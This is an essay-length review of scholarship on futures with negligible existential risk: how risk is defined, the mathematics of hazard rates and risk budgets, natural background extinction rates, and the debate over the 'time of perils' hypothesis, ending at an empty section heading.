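# Long-run futures with negligible existential risk and the institutions they would require

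## What would it mean for existential risk to be negligible?

A civilisation has negligible existential risk if it has brought the danger of its own destruction close to zero and keeps it there for thousands, millions or perhaps billions of years. Humanity has not achieved this. The study of existential risk dates from the early 2000s, and Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) reported that people who had estimated the total risk for this century typically put it at 10 to 20 per cent, relying heavily on subjective judgement. Much of the literature deals with particular dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A smaller body of work, mainly by philosophers, economists and political theorists, deals with futures in which all such dangers are under control. It covers how low the risk would have to be, which institutions could keep it there, and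 whether such a future would be good.

### Three ways to lose the future

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, and existential risk is the probability of such an event over a stated period. Bostrom takes "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so descendants who had evolved or engineered themselves into something other than the present species would still count as survivors. If civilisation made good use of most of its opportunities and then ran down along with the universe, he would class that as an existential success rather than a catastrophe.

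The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), distinguishes three forms of catastrophe. The first is extinction, which is hard to bring about. The review *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment that people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. The second is unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but civilisation never returns. The third is unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation remains intact but is, in Ord's words, "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

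According to the EA Forum's *Dystopia* entry, Ord classifies dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody may want the system, some may want it and impose it on the rest (as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*), or even most people may want it. Bostrom uses a broader category that also includes permanent stagnation, for instance under a stable world regime that blocks all further technological change.

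These definitions count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so they rule out the most obvious way of making a civilisation safe, which is to accept such a tyranny in return for a lower risk of extinction. Suppose that a world government could cut the chance of extinction over the next thousand years from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but had a 15 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Extinction risk would fall by nine tenths, but existential risk would rise from 10 per cent to about 16 per cent.

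Negligible existential risk has to mean that humanity's potential is still intact and that very little threatens it. If the definition considered only the remaining risk, even a permanent tyranny would count as perfectly secure, because humanity would have little potential left to lose and the risk of a further existential catastrophe would be close to zero.

It may also be hard to tell whether an existential catastrophe has already happened. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Hilary Greaves describes a case called "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement reasonably hopes to overthrow it within a lifetime. But the regime's AI technology has made its rule permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and that a later discovery of the lock-in would only reveal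 it. If that is right, people living under a regime cannot prove that their future is still open by pointing to their hope or to how open it appears. Greaves also notes that any definition based on lost value needs a threshold for how large a loss is catastrophic. She suggests that 90 per cent of the expected value of humanity's future would be a sensible threshold, and that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. Claims that a society's existential risk is negligible are therefore vague too.

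### Existential security

Ord calls the goal existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. The EA Forum's *Existential security* entry defines it as "a stable state of negligible existential risk". Ord divides the work of reaching it into two tasks. The first, preserving humanity's potential, is to get out of immediate danger by dealing with the most pressing risks of the next few decades. The second, protecting that potential, is to build lasting safeguards so that the danger does not return, including norms and institutions that would take new risks seriously as soon as they appear. The tasks overlap, and Ord expects people to work on both at once. In Ord's scheme, humanity would turn to a long reflection on what to do with its future only after reaching existential security.

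Ord says the total existential risk over all future time must be small. He does not require it to be zero, and thinks that pursuing zero risk could backfire.

The phrase "existential security" has a second meaning in international relations. Nathan Sears, in *Existential Security* (2020), uses it for a framework of security policy centered on protecting humankind, rather than the state as in "national security". Ord uses it for a condition that policy might one day achieve. The distinction matters because the policy could undermine the condition. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, observe that the language of security has historically served to justify exceptional measures, and worry that a planetary version would license a global security elite to pursue its own interests in humanity's name. If such a regime became permanent and bad enough, it would be an existential catastrophe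 in Ord's sense.

### What a constant hazard does

Suppose the hazard rate *r*, the risk of catastrophe per year given survival until then, never changes. The chance of surviving *T* years is then (1 − *r*)^*T*, which for small *r* is very nearly exp(−*rT*), and the average time until catastrophe is 1/*r* years. A risk of 1 per cent per century, which would be far lower than the estimates above, gives an expected span of 100 centuries, about as long as the time since farming began.

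| Constant hazard per year | Expected span | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (about 1% per century) | 10,000 years | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 37% | effectively zero |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion years | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion years | 99.99% | 90% |

A billion years is a natural yardstick because the Earth may stay habitable for roughly that long. A civilisation facing a constant existential risk would need that risk to be about 1 in 10 billion per year, or 1 in 100 million per century, to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a billion years.

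For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years, existential risk would have to stay below two in a million per century. David Thorstad makes this calculation in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) and gives 1.6 in a million, though the exact figure is nearer 1.8. Ord estimates the risk this century at about one in six, so it would have to fall by a factor of about 90,000. Thorstad uses the calculation to argue that modest-looking changes in total risk can conceal enormous changes in the risk per century, which is correct if the risk per century is constant.

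Only a further 175-fold cut in the hazard rate would raise the chance of lasting a billion years from 1 in 100 million to 90 per cent. Because the chance of survival depends exponentially on the hazard rate, lasting that long goes from practically impossible to likely within a fairly narrow band of rates. Nearly all of the difficulty lies in bringing the rate down to anywhere near that band.

### The risk budget

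If existential risk falls fast enough from one century to the next, the chance of surviving indefinitely can be high. In Ord's example, the risk is 1 per cent in the first century and falls by a tenth in each century after that, to 0.9 per cent, 0.81 per cent and so on. The chance of surviving every century, without limit, is then 0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × …, or about 90.46 per cent.

*Survival Strategies* (2008) gives a conversion that helps explain how infinitely many risks can leave so good a chance of survival. If each period's risk is a fixed fraction *b* of the last, the infinite future carries about as much risk as 1/(1 − *b*) periods at the starting level. In Ord's example *b* is 0.9, so the infinite future is about as dangerous as ten centuries at 1 per cent per century.

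In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic model of technology and catastrophe, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state the general rule that the probability of never suffering a catastrophe is exp(−*X*), where *X* is the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time. The chance of lasting survival is therefore positive if *X* is finite and zero if it is infinite.

This makes sense of Ord's idea of a risk budget. To keep a 90 per cent chance of never failing, the hazards of all future centuries must add up to no more than about 0.105. A century at 1 per cent uses almost a tenth of that, and eleven such centuries would exceed it. A century at one in six, Ord's estimate for the present one, uses more than the whole budget, so existential security is far off if that estimate is roughly right. Ord compares the budget to a non-renewable resource because caution in later centuries cannot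 restore what an earlier one has used. Divided equally over a billion years, the budget allows each century a risk of about 1 in 100 million.

For a civilisation to have any chance of surviving for ever, its risk of catastrophe must fall fast enough that the total across all centuries is finite. Suppose two civilisations both start with a risk of 1 per cent per century. In the first, the risk in century *n* is 1 per cent divided by *n*, so it is a half per cent in the second century and a third of a per cent in the third. The risk approaches zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. In the second, the risk is 1 per cent divided by *n*². These risks add up to only about 1.6 per cent, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 98.4 per cent.

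The civilisation whose risk in century *n* is 1 per cent divided by *n* is doomed eventually, but it still has about an 85 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, and its chance of survival does not fall to one half until some 7 × 10²⁹ centuries have passed. Physical limits will probably end any civilisation long before that, so the cumulative risk up to whatever limit applies matters more in practice than the strict condition for surviving for ever. A constant risk per century can also be negligible if it is low enough for the span in question, but any constant risk that people today would think of as safe is too high.

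Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) show in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that an entity can have a non-zero chance of surviving for ever if the number of its copies grows only as the logarithm of time. In their idealised model, the copies are kept in separate locations and each has the same fixed chance *μ* of disappearing in a given period, so all *n* copies vanish together with probability *μ* to the power *n*. With logarithmic growth, this probability falls as a power of time. If the growth is quick enough, it falls faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is time, and the risks have a finite sum. The result depends on the copies failing independently. Hard drives in different cities come close to this, but it is much less clear that settlements, states or planets would, since a war, an ideology or an engineered disease can travel between them.

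### Risks of staying and risks of moving

A single hazard rate combines dangers that behave differently. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* entry, crediting Bostrom, distinguishes state risks from transition risks, also called step risks. A state risk accrues for as long as a condition lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit in the next two centuries than in the next one because there is more time for it to do so. A transition risk arises from moving from one condition to another, and its size does not in general depend on how long the transition takes. The entry gives the development of advanced AI as perhaps the clearest example.

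A state risk uses up the budget for as long as the state lasts, while a transition risk uses it up only once. Ten transitions at 1 per cent each would fit within the budget, provided that they were the last ten and there was almost no other risk. A state risk of 1 per cent per century would exceed it within little more than a thousand years. An endless series of transitions, each with the same fixed risk, would be no better than a constant hazard, because the risk would accumulate with every transition as it otherwise would with every year.

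Standing still does not solve the problem, because state risks would stay at their current level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if the world were reset enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe. Whether moving forward would make the world safer is debated. Supporters of the "time of perils" hypothesis think that risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through a limited period.

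### When nobody knows the hazard

All of these calculations assume a known hazard, but nobody knows what the hazard is. Accounting for that uncertainty changes the results in a direction that many people find surprising.

Suppose someone has 90 per cent credence that the hazard is 1 per cent per century for ever, and 10 per cent credence that it is 1 in 10 billion per year. Civilisation would last 10,000 years on average under the first view and 10 billion under the second. Weighted by credence, the two views contribute 9,000 years and 1 billion years to the expected duration, so more than 99.99 per cent of it comes from the view this person thinks is probably false.

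The chance of surviving a billion years is about 9 per cent, nearly all of the 10 per cent credence in the safe case. Averaging the two hazards first gives about 0.9 per cent per century, which wrongly makes surviving that long practically impossible. The error comes from ignoring that survival is evidence of safety. In a dangerous world most civilisations are gone after 50,000 years, so someone who found civilisation still standing at that point should have raised their credence in the safe case from 10 per cent to about 94. The hazard that a reasonable observer would expect therefore falls over time, even though the true hazard is constant in either case.

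The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* applies this to a figure from the Stern Review on climate change, which put the risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent per year in order to discount future costs and benefits. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of surviving one century would be about 90 per cent, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be less than 1 in 22,000. The essay finds the first number plausible and the second much too low, partly because nobody is sure of the 0.1 per cent rate. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks it is too high by a factor of at least ten. Someone who finds Stern's rate and a tenth of it equally credible should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18 per cent, which is about 4,000 times the chance under Stern's rate alone.

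None of this makes the safe case likely. The 10 per cent in the example is an assumption, and the 9 per cent chance of surviving a billion years follows almost directly from it. With those credences, civilisation lasts a billion years on average but has an even chance of ending within about 8,000. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a credence of 5 or 10 per cent that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5 per cent or 50, the reply was that the figure was a subjective judgement and that 0.5 seemed too low. That is honest, but it is weak support for a number on which almost all of the expected future depends.

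Uncertainty also weakens any claim to have reached safety. Bostrom observes that when an analysis gives a disaster an extremely small probability, the chance that the analysis has a hidden flaw may be much higher. Suppose that a future civilisation's best models put its risk at 1 in 10 billion per year, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the models are badly wrong, and that if they are wrong the true risk is 1 in 10,000 per year. The overall risk for the coming year is then about 1 in 10 million, a thousand times the models' estimate.

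Yet the possibility that the models are flawed lowers the civilisation's chance of lasting a billion years only from 90.5 per cent to 90.4, because the models are either sound or flawed from the start and the chance of a flaw does not recur every year. A civilisation therefore has to be safe to one part in 10 billion, and have good reason to think it is, but it does not have to be certain to that degree, which no institution could ever be.

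### The background rate from nature

Some existential risk would remain from natural hazards even if people never did anything dangerous again. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) derives a limit on this natural risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has already survived for at least 200,000 years. This method doesn't require a list of every natural hazard, which might leave something out.

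If the yearly extinction rate is *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is exp(−*μt*), so a high rate would make humanity's long survival very improbable. A rate above about 1 in 14,000 per year would make 200,000 years of survival less than a millionth as likely as a negligible rate would, which all but rules out such rates. A rate above 1 in 87,000 would make it less than a tenth as likely, which is a weaker reason to reject such rates. If we count survival from the origin of the genus *Homo*, some 2 million years ago, the same one-tenth standard gives a bound of 1 in 870,000.

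Only survivors can look back at their own record, which could make the extinction rate seem lower than it is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias by assuming that a species needs some further development, such as language or science, before it can study its past. If that development happens by chance in a single step, the bias shifts the bounds on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is on average. This is because, at a high extinction rate, the few species that survived long enough to study their past would mostly have developed early and so have short records. A long record is therefore still evidence of a low rate. The argument fails only if early development is practically impossible, for instance if it takes a fixed 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible, partly because signs of modern behaviour such as artwork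 and advanced tools appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

Other evidence is consistent with these bounds. Mammal species typically die out at rates below them, and so did earlier human species. Volcanic eruptions of over 1,000 cubic kilometres may occur every 17,000 years, which would exceed the bound of 1 in 87,000 if each caused extinction. But communities in South Africa thrived through the largest eruption of the past 2 million years, about 74,000 years ago.

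The bounds don't cover dangers that earlier humans did not face, such as nuclear weapons. Modern conditions can also make natural events more dangerous. A small asteroid impact might be mistaken for a nuclear attack, and a disease that would once have died out locally can now spread by air travel. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that risks of human origin are probably larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, then by his estimate the extinction risk that year was more than four times the loosest of the bounds on annual natural risk.

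These figures are ceilings on the natural rate, and the true rate could be far lower. But a ceiling of 1 in 870,000 per year is still more than 10,000 times too high to assure survival for a billion years, and a 2-million-year record is too short to establish a low enough ceiling. Over a billion years, natural hazards stop being negligible. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike about once in 6 million years, or about 170 times in a billion. Even if these impacts were the only existential risk, a civilisation would have to keep its chance of failing to deflect or outlive each one to about 1 in 1,600 to stay within its total risk limit.

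## Is there good reason to expect risk to fall that far?

To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, a civilisation would need to hold its existential risk to about 1 in 100 million per century. Several estimates for the present century are close to 20 per cent. If they are right, the risk would have to fall by a factor of about 20 million. According to the time of perils hypothesis, risk will fall steeply if humanity survives the present danger. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many planetary civilisations invent the means to destroy themselves and only some survive.

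David Thorstad has examined the hypothesis at length. His *High risk, low reward* (2023) is mainly about the value of reducing existential risk today, but that value depends on how safe later centuries will be.

### How much depends on the later risk

Thorstad begins with a model of Ord's, the Simple Model. Every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r*, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. The expected value of the future is then

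*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth four centuries like this one if existential risk stays at 20 per cent per century, and 999 if it stays at 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting the century itself and everything that may follow, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. A 10 per cent cut is therefore worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20 per cent or 0.2 per cent, because a higher risk makes the cut larger in absolute terms but the expected future proportionally shorter.

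Measures that last longer are worth more, though less than one might expect. Eliminating all risk for the next ten centuries is worth only ten centuries if the risk then returns to its old level. Cutting the risk by 90 per cent in every century for ever, from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, is worth 45 centuries. Assuming that later centuries will be more valuable than this one strengthens the case for reducing risk, but it does so most for those who think the risk is low. If a century's value grows with the square of its number, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20 per cent, and 49,950 times as much when it is 0.2 per cent. Thorstad concludes that, contrary to what most people assume, pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it.

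Pessimists can escape this conclusion if the risk will fall. In Thorstad's time of perils model, the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and a much lower *r*ₗ in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the perilous period, which never exceeds *fv*. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. Thorstad works out the value of a 10 per cent cut when *r* is 20 per cent, measured in present centuries:

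| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the perilous period lasts two centuries, each tenfold drop in the later risk makes a cut in risk ten times as valuable. If it lasts fifty, the later risk makes no visible difference, because the chance of surviving fifty centuries at 20 per cent risk per century is about 1 in 70,000. So a pessimist who thinks that reducing risk is enormously valuable has to believe that the perilous period will be short and that the risk after it will be very low.

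The lowest later risk in the table, 0.01 per cent, is still 10,000 times too high for a civilisation to expect to last a billion years. Thorstad is therefore testing a weaker claim than such a long future would require, and argues that the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall don't support even that weaker claim.

### Will humanity grow wiser?

Sagan thought that humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom, and that it would be safer once its wisdom caught up. Ord develops the idea by treating humanity as a single agent in its infancy, which could acquire "civilisational virtues" such as prudence, patience and self-discipline even if individuals changed little. Bostrom suggested that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks.

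Thorstad objects that nobody has explained what it would mean for humanity to become wise, why we should expect this to happen soon, or how it would cut the risk by a factor of thousands. One possible mechanism is greater patience. Governments can appoint commissioners or convene citizens' assemblies to represent future generations, and reforms like these have led to more emphasis on climate risk. But reducing existential risk for the sake of people in the far future might require great sacrifices, and voters may well reject a government that is much more patient than they are. Thorstad makes a similar case about political unity.

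The trends Bostrom describes could happen, but they are moderate, and it is hard to see how they alone could reduce the risk by seven orders of magnitude. A wiser civilisation would presumably adopt effective measures sooner, but we would still need to know what those measures were and how low they could bring the risk.

### Will richer societies buy safety?

Economists have a more precise argument, based on an analogy with pollution. As a poor country industrialises, its environment gets worse. Once incomes are high enough, people gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on protecting the environment and the damage may begin to fall. Economists call this rise and fall an environmental Kuznets curve. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that existential risk would follow the same curve.

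As Thorstad sets out the model, one sector of the economy produces consumption *C* and another produces safety *H*, each using its own technology and workers. The hazard rate is

*k* × *C*^*ε* × *H*^(−*β*)

where *k* is a constant, *ε* measures how strongly consumption raises the risk and *β* measures how strongly safety lowers it. Aschenbrenner proves that the best allocation of resources drives the risk towards zero under two main conditions. The benefit of extra consumption has to shrink quickly enough as people get richer, and *ε* must not be much larger than *β*. If so, society moves workers and scientists into safety fast enough to have a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

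Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but doubts that consumption is what makes the world dangerous. Consumption may drive the risk from climate change, but pessimists mostly worry about engineered diseases and advanced AI, where the danger grows with technology. Replacing consumption with technology in the equation would be a substantial change, because technology is an input to both sectors and the proofs might not carry over.

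Safety research can also create new dangers. With present technology, extra labour can't stop a large asteroid, so full protection would require a way to deflect it. But Ord and others have argued against developing deflection technology, because people could also use it to steer asteroids towards the Earth.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version of the model changes the source of the danger. The hazard rate is now

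*k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

Here *A* is the level of technology, which also sets the most society could consume, and *x* is the share of that maximum it actually consumes. Society gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. Because *α* is positive, better technology always makes the world more dangerous if *x* stays the same. In a footnote, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they believe the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft.

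Long-term survival is possible in this model only if two things are true.

- *β* must be greater than *α*. Society can then lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. If *β* is not greater than *α*, only a fall in consumption towards zero could prevent an eventual catastrophe.
- *γ*, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, must be greater than 1. There is then a ceiling on how well off consumption can make people, so a rich society loses little by consuming less and still has a whole civilisation to protect. If *γ* is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

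Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with *γ* at 1.5, technology growing by 2 per cent a year and a current hazard of 0.1 per cent a year. In this example, the hazard rises for about another 25 years and then declines for ever, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making.

This answers part of Thorstad's objection, since the risk still falls even though technology is now its source. The asteroid example is harder to answer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that *β* is greater than *α*, which amounts to assuming that a large enough sacrifice can always offset the danger from whatever people invent. That is close to what Thorstad doubts. It may be true of most technologies, but a single exception could end civilisation.

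The hazard would also fall slowly. In the long run, the best policy keeps it proportional to *C*^(1 − *γ*), so with *γ* at 1.5, consumption must rise a hundredfold for the hazard to fall tenfold. For the hazard to fall from 0.1 per cent a year to 1 in 10 billion, consumption would have to rise by a factor of roughly 100 trillion, which would take about 4,000 years at the simulation's long-run growth rate of 0.8 per cent a year. With *γ* at 2, consumption would have to rise by a factor of 10 million. A planner who discounted the future less would spend on safety sooner, but the long-run relationship between hazard and consumption would be the same.

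It isn't clear that growth can last that long. Thorstad points out in another context that 2.1 per cent annual growth would bring income per person to more than 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries, and takes this as a reason not to project exponential growth indefinitely. If growth stopped early in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard would stop falling and stay constant, making catastrophe eventually inevitable.

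### Who would keep paying?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner always chooses the best policy, but real governments may not. Thorstad notes that safety from existential risk is a global public good: everyone benefits from it whoever pays, so each country would prefer to leave the cost to others. Even the largest countries bear only a fraction of the risk. Cognitive biases and short election cycles make the problem worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their policy results depend on the planner choosing well, and cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from optimal even for people who discount the future at conventional rates.

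How much this weakens the argument depends on the kind of failure. In the model, governments that always gave survival a twentieth of its proper weight would start making sacrifices later, and the hazard would peak higher but still tend towards zero afterwards. Humanity might not survive until then, because the higher peak could push the total risk far above the budget.

A lapse in policy would be far worse. With the simulation's parameters, people about 325 years from now would be giving up more than 97 per cent of what they could consume. They would still be some 16 times richer than people are today, and the hazard would be about 0.04 per cent a year. But if they started consuming everything they could, the hazard would jump to about 0.7 per year, and civilisation would be expected to last less than a year and a half.

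The parameters are only illustrative, and a real society might have cheaper ways of staying safe. But in this model, the underlying technology gets more dangerous every year, and the risk is low only because people keep spending on safety. Growth can explain why they would be willing to spend, but it doesn't guarantee that they will do so without interruption for thousands of years.

### Could the world run out of dangerous inventions?

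Risk might also fall if there are only so many dangerous technologies to discover. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where some of the balls might be destructive. If the urn holds a limited number of balls, the drawing must eventually stop. A civilisation at technological maturity, having developed nearly all feasible technologies, would face few new dangers.

The mathematics is favourable if the danger lies in discovery itself. Suppose each doubling of technological capability carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe and nothing else is dangerous. If capability can rise a millionfold before it reaches its limit, about 20 doublings remain, and humanity has an 82 per cent chance of getting through them all. If it can rise by a factor of a trillion trillion, about 80 doublings remain and the chance is 45 per cent.

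A society could also choose to limit its technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a "Russian roulette" model by the economist Chad Jones, in which every advance carries some risk of existential catastrophe. If *γ* is greater than 1 in this model, the best policy is to develop technology up to some finite level and then stop. How fast society reaches that level doesn't affect the total risk, because the danger of each advance doesn't depend on when it happens.

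But a technological ceiling would stop new dangers from arriving while leaving existing ones, such as nuclear weapons, in place. A civilisation at the ceiling would face whatever constant hazard those produced. That hazard could be tiny if defences had matured along with weapons, but it could also be 1 per cent a century, which is far too high.

The ceiling argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument from growth. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, the hazard depends on the technologies that already exist, and survival requires technology to keep advancing so that people can afford more and more safety. In Jones's model, the hazard comes from the advances themselves, and the best policy is to stop advancing. Anyone who cites both as reasons for optimism has to explain which dangers each model describes, and why the hazard would not remain too high once growth ends.

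We also don't know how near the ceiling is. Thorstad observes that pessimists think risk is high because of new technologies, and that future technologies will probably be far more powerful than today's. By the same reasoning, risk should be higher in the future. A ceiling would reverse that conclusion only once humanity got close to it. If that took fifty centuries, with a 20 per cent existential risk in each, a civilisation would almost certainly not survive long enough to get there.

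### Risks that happen once

Thorstad's Simple Model assumes the same risk in every century, a premise that *Extinction risk and longtermism* disputes. Some of the largest risks that pessimists fear are transition risks, which humanity may face only once. Artificial superintelligence might kill everyone when it arrives, but if humanity survived its arrival, the risk might not persist. It might also never be built. The essay quotes the economist Talbot Page, who wrote that with some hypothetical catastrophes there is "only one 'trial'". The hypothesis is either true or false, and waiting another century does not repeat the experiment.

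Quoting a risk per century can hide a limit on the total risk. For example, a technology might carry a one-off 20 per cent risk of catastrophe when someone develops it, and there might be a 10 per cent chance each century that someone does. The risk from it in the coming century would be 2 per cent, but the total risk could never exceed 20 per cent. Projecting 2 per cent per century forward for ever would wrongly imply that catastrophe was certain.

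Humanity might survive even several such transitions. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* generalises the model Thorstad uses so that it allows for a series of "great filters", periods of unusually high risk separated by safer ones. The time of perils hypothesis is the case with a single filter. With the paper's default settings, adding a second filter lowers the value of a brief reduction in risk today by just under a fifth, roughly the loss one would expect if that filter carried a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe. The hypothesis can therefore keep much of its importance without being exactly right, though the period after the last filter must still be very safe and very long.

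It is hard to know which risks are of this kind. The development of nuclear weapons was also a transition, and the danger it created has lasted ever since. Advanced AI could do the same. *Extinction risk and longtermism* concedes that some risk might remain after superintelligence arrives, unless a benign system gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. Such a system would be a singleton, a single agency with no equal or superior, and it might suppress other existential risks as well. Thorstad leaves this possibility out of *High risk, low reward*, saying it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. This is a significant gap, because many pessimists regard AI as both the main danger and the most likely way out of it.

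The transition-risk reply therefore succeeds against the assumption of a constant hazard, because high risk this century does not prove that risk will be high in later ones. To show that later risk will be near zero, its defenders must also explain what would control the remaining dangers, and the benign singleton is only an outline of such an explanation.

### Is a small chance enough?

Other critics do not dispute Thorstad's judgement that the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis are inconclusive, but deny that this matters much. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) objects to drawing conclusions about expected value from a model that is only probably right. Chappell argues that inconclusive arguments can still matter a great deal, since even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high.

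By Thorstad's figures, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1 centuries in the Simple Model, but 160 centuries if there are two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.01 per cent. Someone who gives the Simple Model a credence of 99 per cent and the second case 1 per cent should value the cut at about 1.7 centuries, 17 times its value in the Simple Model alone. If they gave the second case a credence of 1 in 100,000, it would add less than 2 per cent to the Simple Model's value. The value of the cut therefore depends heavily on whether 1 per cent is a reasonable credence.

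The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If there is a 10 per cent chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else would destroy humanity first, then reducing risk today is 100 times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed. That difference hardly matters if the future could contain 10^52 people. Bentham's Bulldog also rejects the premise that each century has a modest value, because a civilisation that spread through space might create enormous value even if it lasted only 10,000 years.

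Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) is a reply to both. The versions of the hypothesis behind very high estimates combine four claims:

- existential risk is startlingly high now, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent this century
- it will drop dramatically within a few centuries
- the drop will be four or five orders of magnitude
- the risk will then stay low, without exception, for a million or a billion years

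Thorstad thinks that a conjunction like this has a very low probability by default, because it competes with countless other detailed stories about the future, most of which must be false. Anyone can name more scenarios with huge stakes, such as Thorstad's "time of Carol", in which a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. Choosing between such scenarios requires arguing about how plausible they are, not simply assigning one of them a probability of 1 per cent.

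In a comment on that reply, Chappell said that the 1 per cent was illustrative, and that scenarios like Thorstad's were nowhere near as credible as the time of perils. Chappell added that Thorstad had originally argued only that the case for the hypothesis was inconclusive, and had not shown that its probability was negligible. Chappell seems to be right about this last point. But Thorstad is right that a calculation that assumes a credence of 1 per cent can't justify that credence, and the value of a safe future, however great, is not evidence that it will happen.

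### How likely is near-zero risk?

Much of the dispute is about whether to spend money on reducing existential risk now, which depends partly on whether risk is high today and whether it will fall soon. A civilisation can become safe eventually even if neither is true. If today's risk is lower than the pessimists think, safety is closer, so Thorstad's first claim can be false without making near-zero risk less likely. The probability that humanity reaches lasting safety by some route must therefore be at least as high as the probability that all four of Thorstad's claims are true, and could be much higher.

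The fall doesn't have to be sudden either. A comment on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* notes that the future keeps an enormous expected value even if the risk in century *N* only declines in proportion to 1/*N*. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the time of perils is very long, with risk above 0.1 per cent for almost 200 centuries, but the chance of lasting a billion years is still about 3 per cent. Thorstad's table gives such bleak results for long perilous periods because it holds the risk at 20 per cent until the period ends.

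The comparison with the time of Carol is also misleading here. Carol's dictatorship is one detailed story among countless others, whereas many different histories would fit the broad description "risk eventually becomes low enough for civilisation to last a billion years". The number of competing stories is therefore a poor reason to give that description either a tiny probability or a large one. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that, with so much unknown, it would be overconfident to hold either a very high or a very low probability that humans will survive for a billion years. That warning is sensible, but it doesn't help us choose between 1 per cent and 30 per cent.

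No one has derived a probability of near-zero risk from evidence, and the published figures are judgements or illustrations. The arguments do more to show what safety would require than how likely it is. Wealth would help only if people kept spending it on protection. A technological ceiling would help if someone could contain the dangers that already existed when humanity reached it, and surviving a dangerous transition would help if the resulting world could prevent the next one. In each case, the fall in risk depends on continued effort by people or whatever succeeds them.

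## What would protective institutions have to do?

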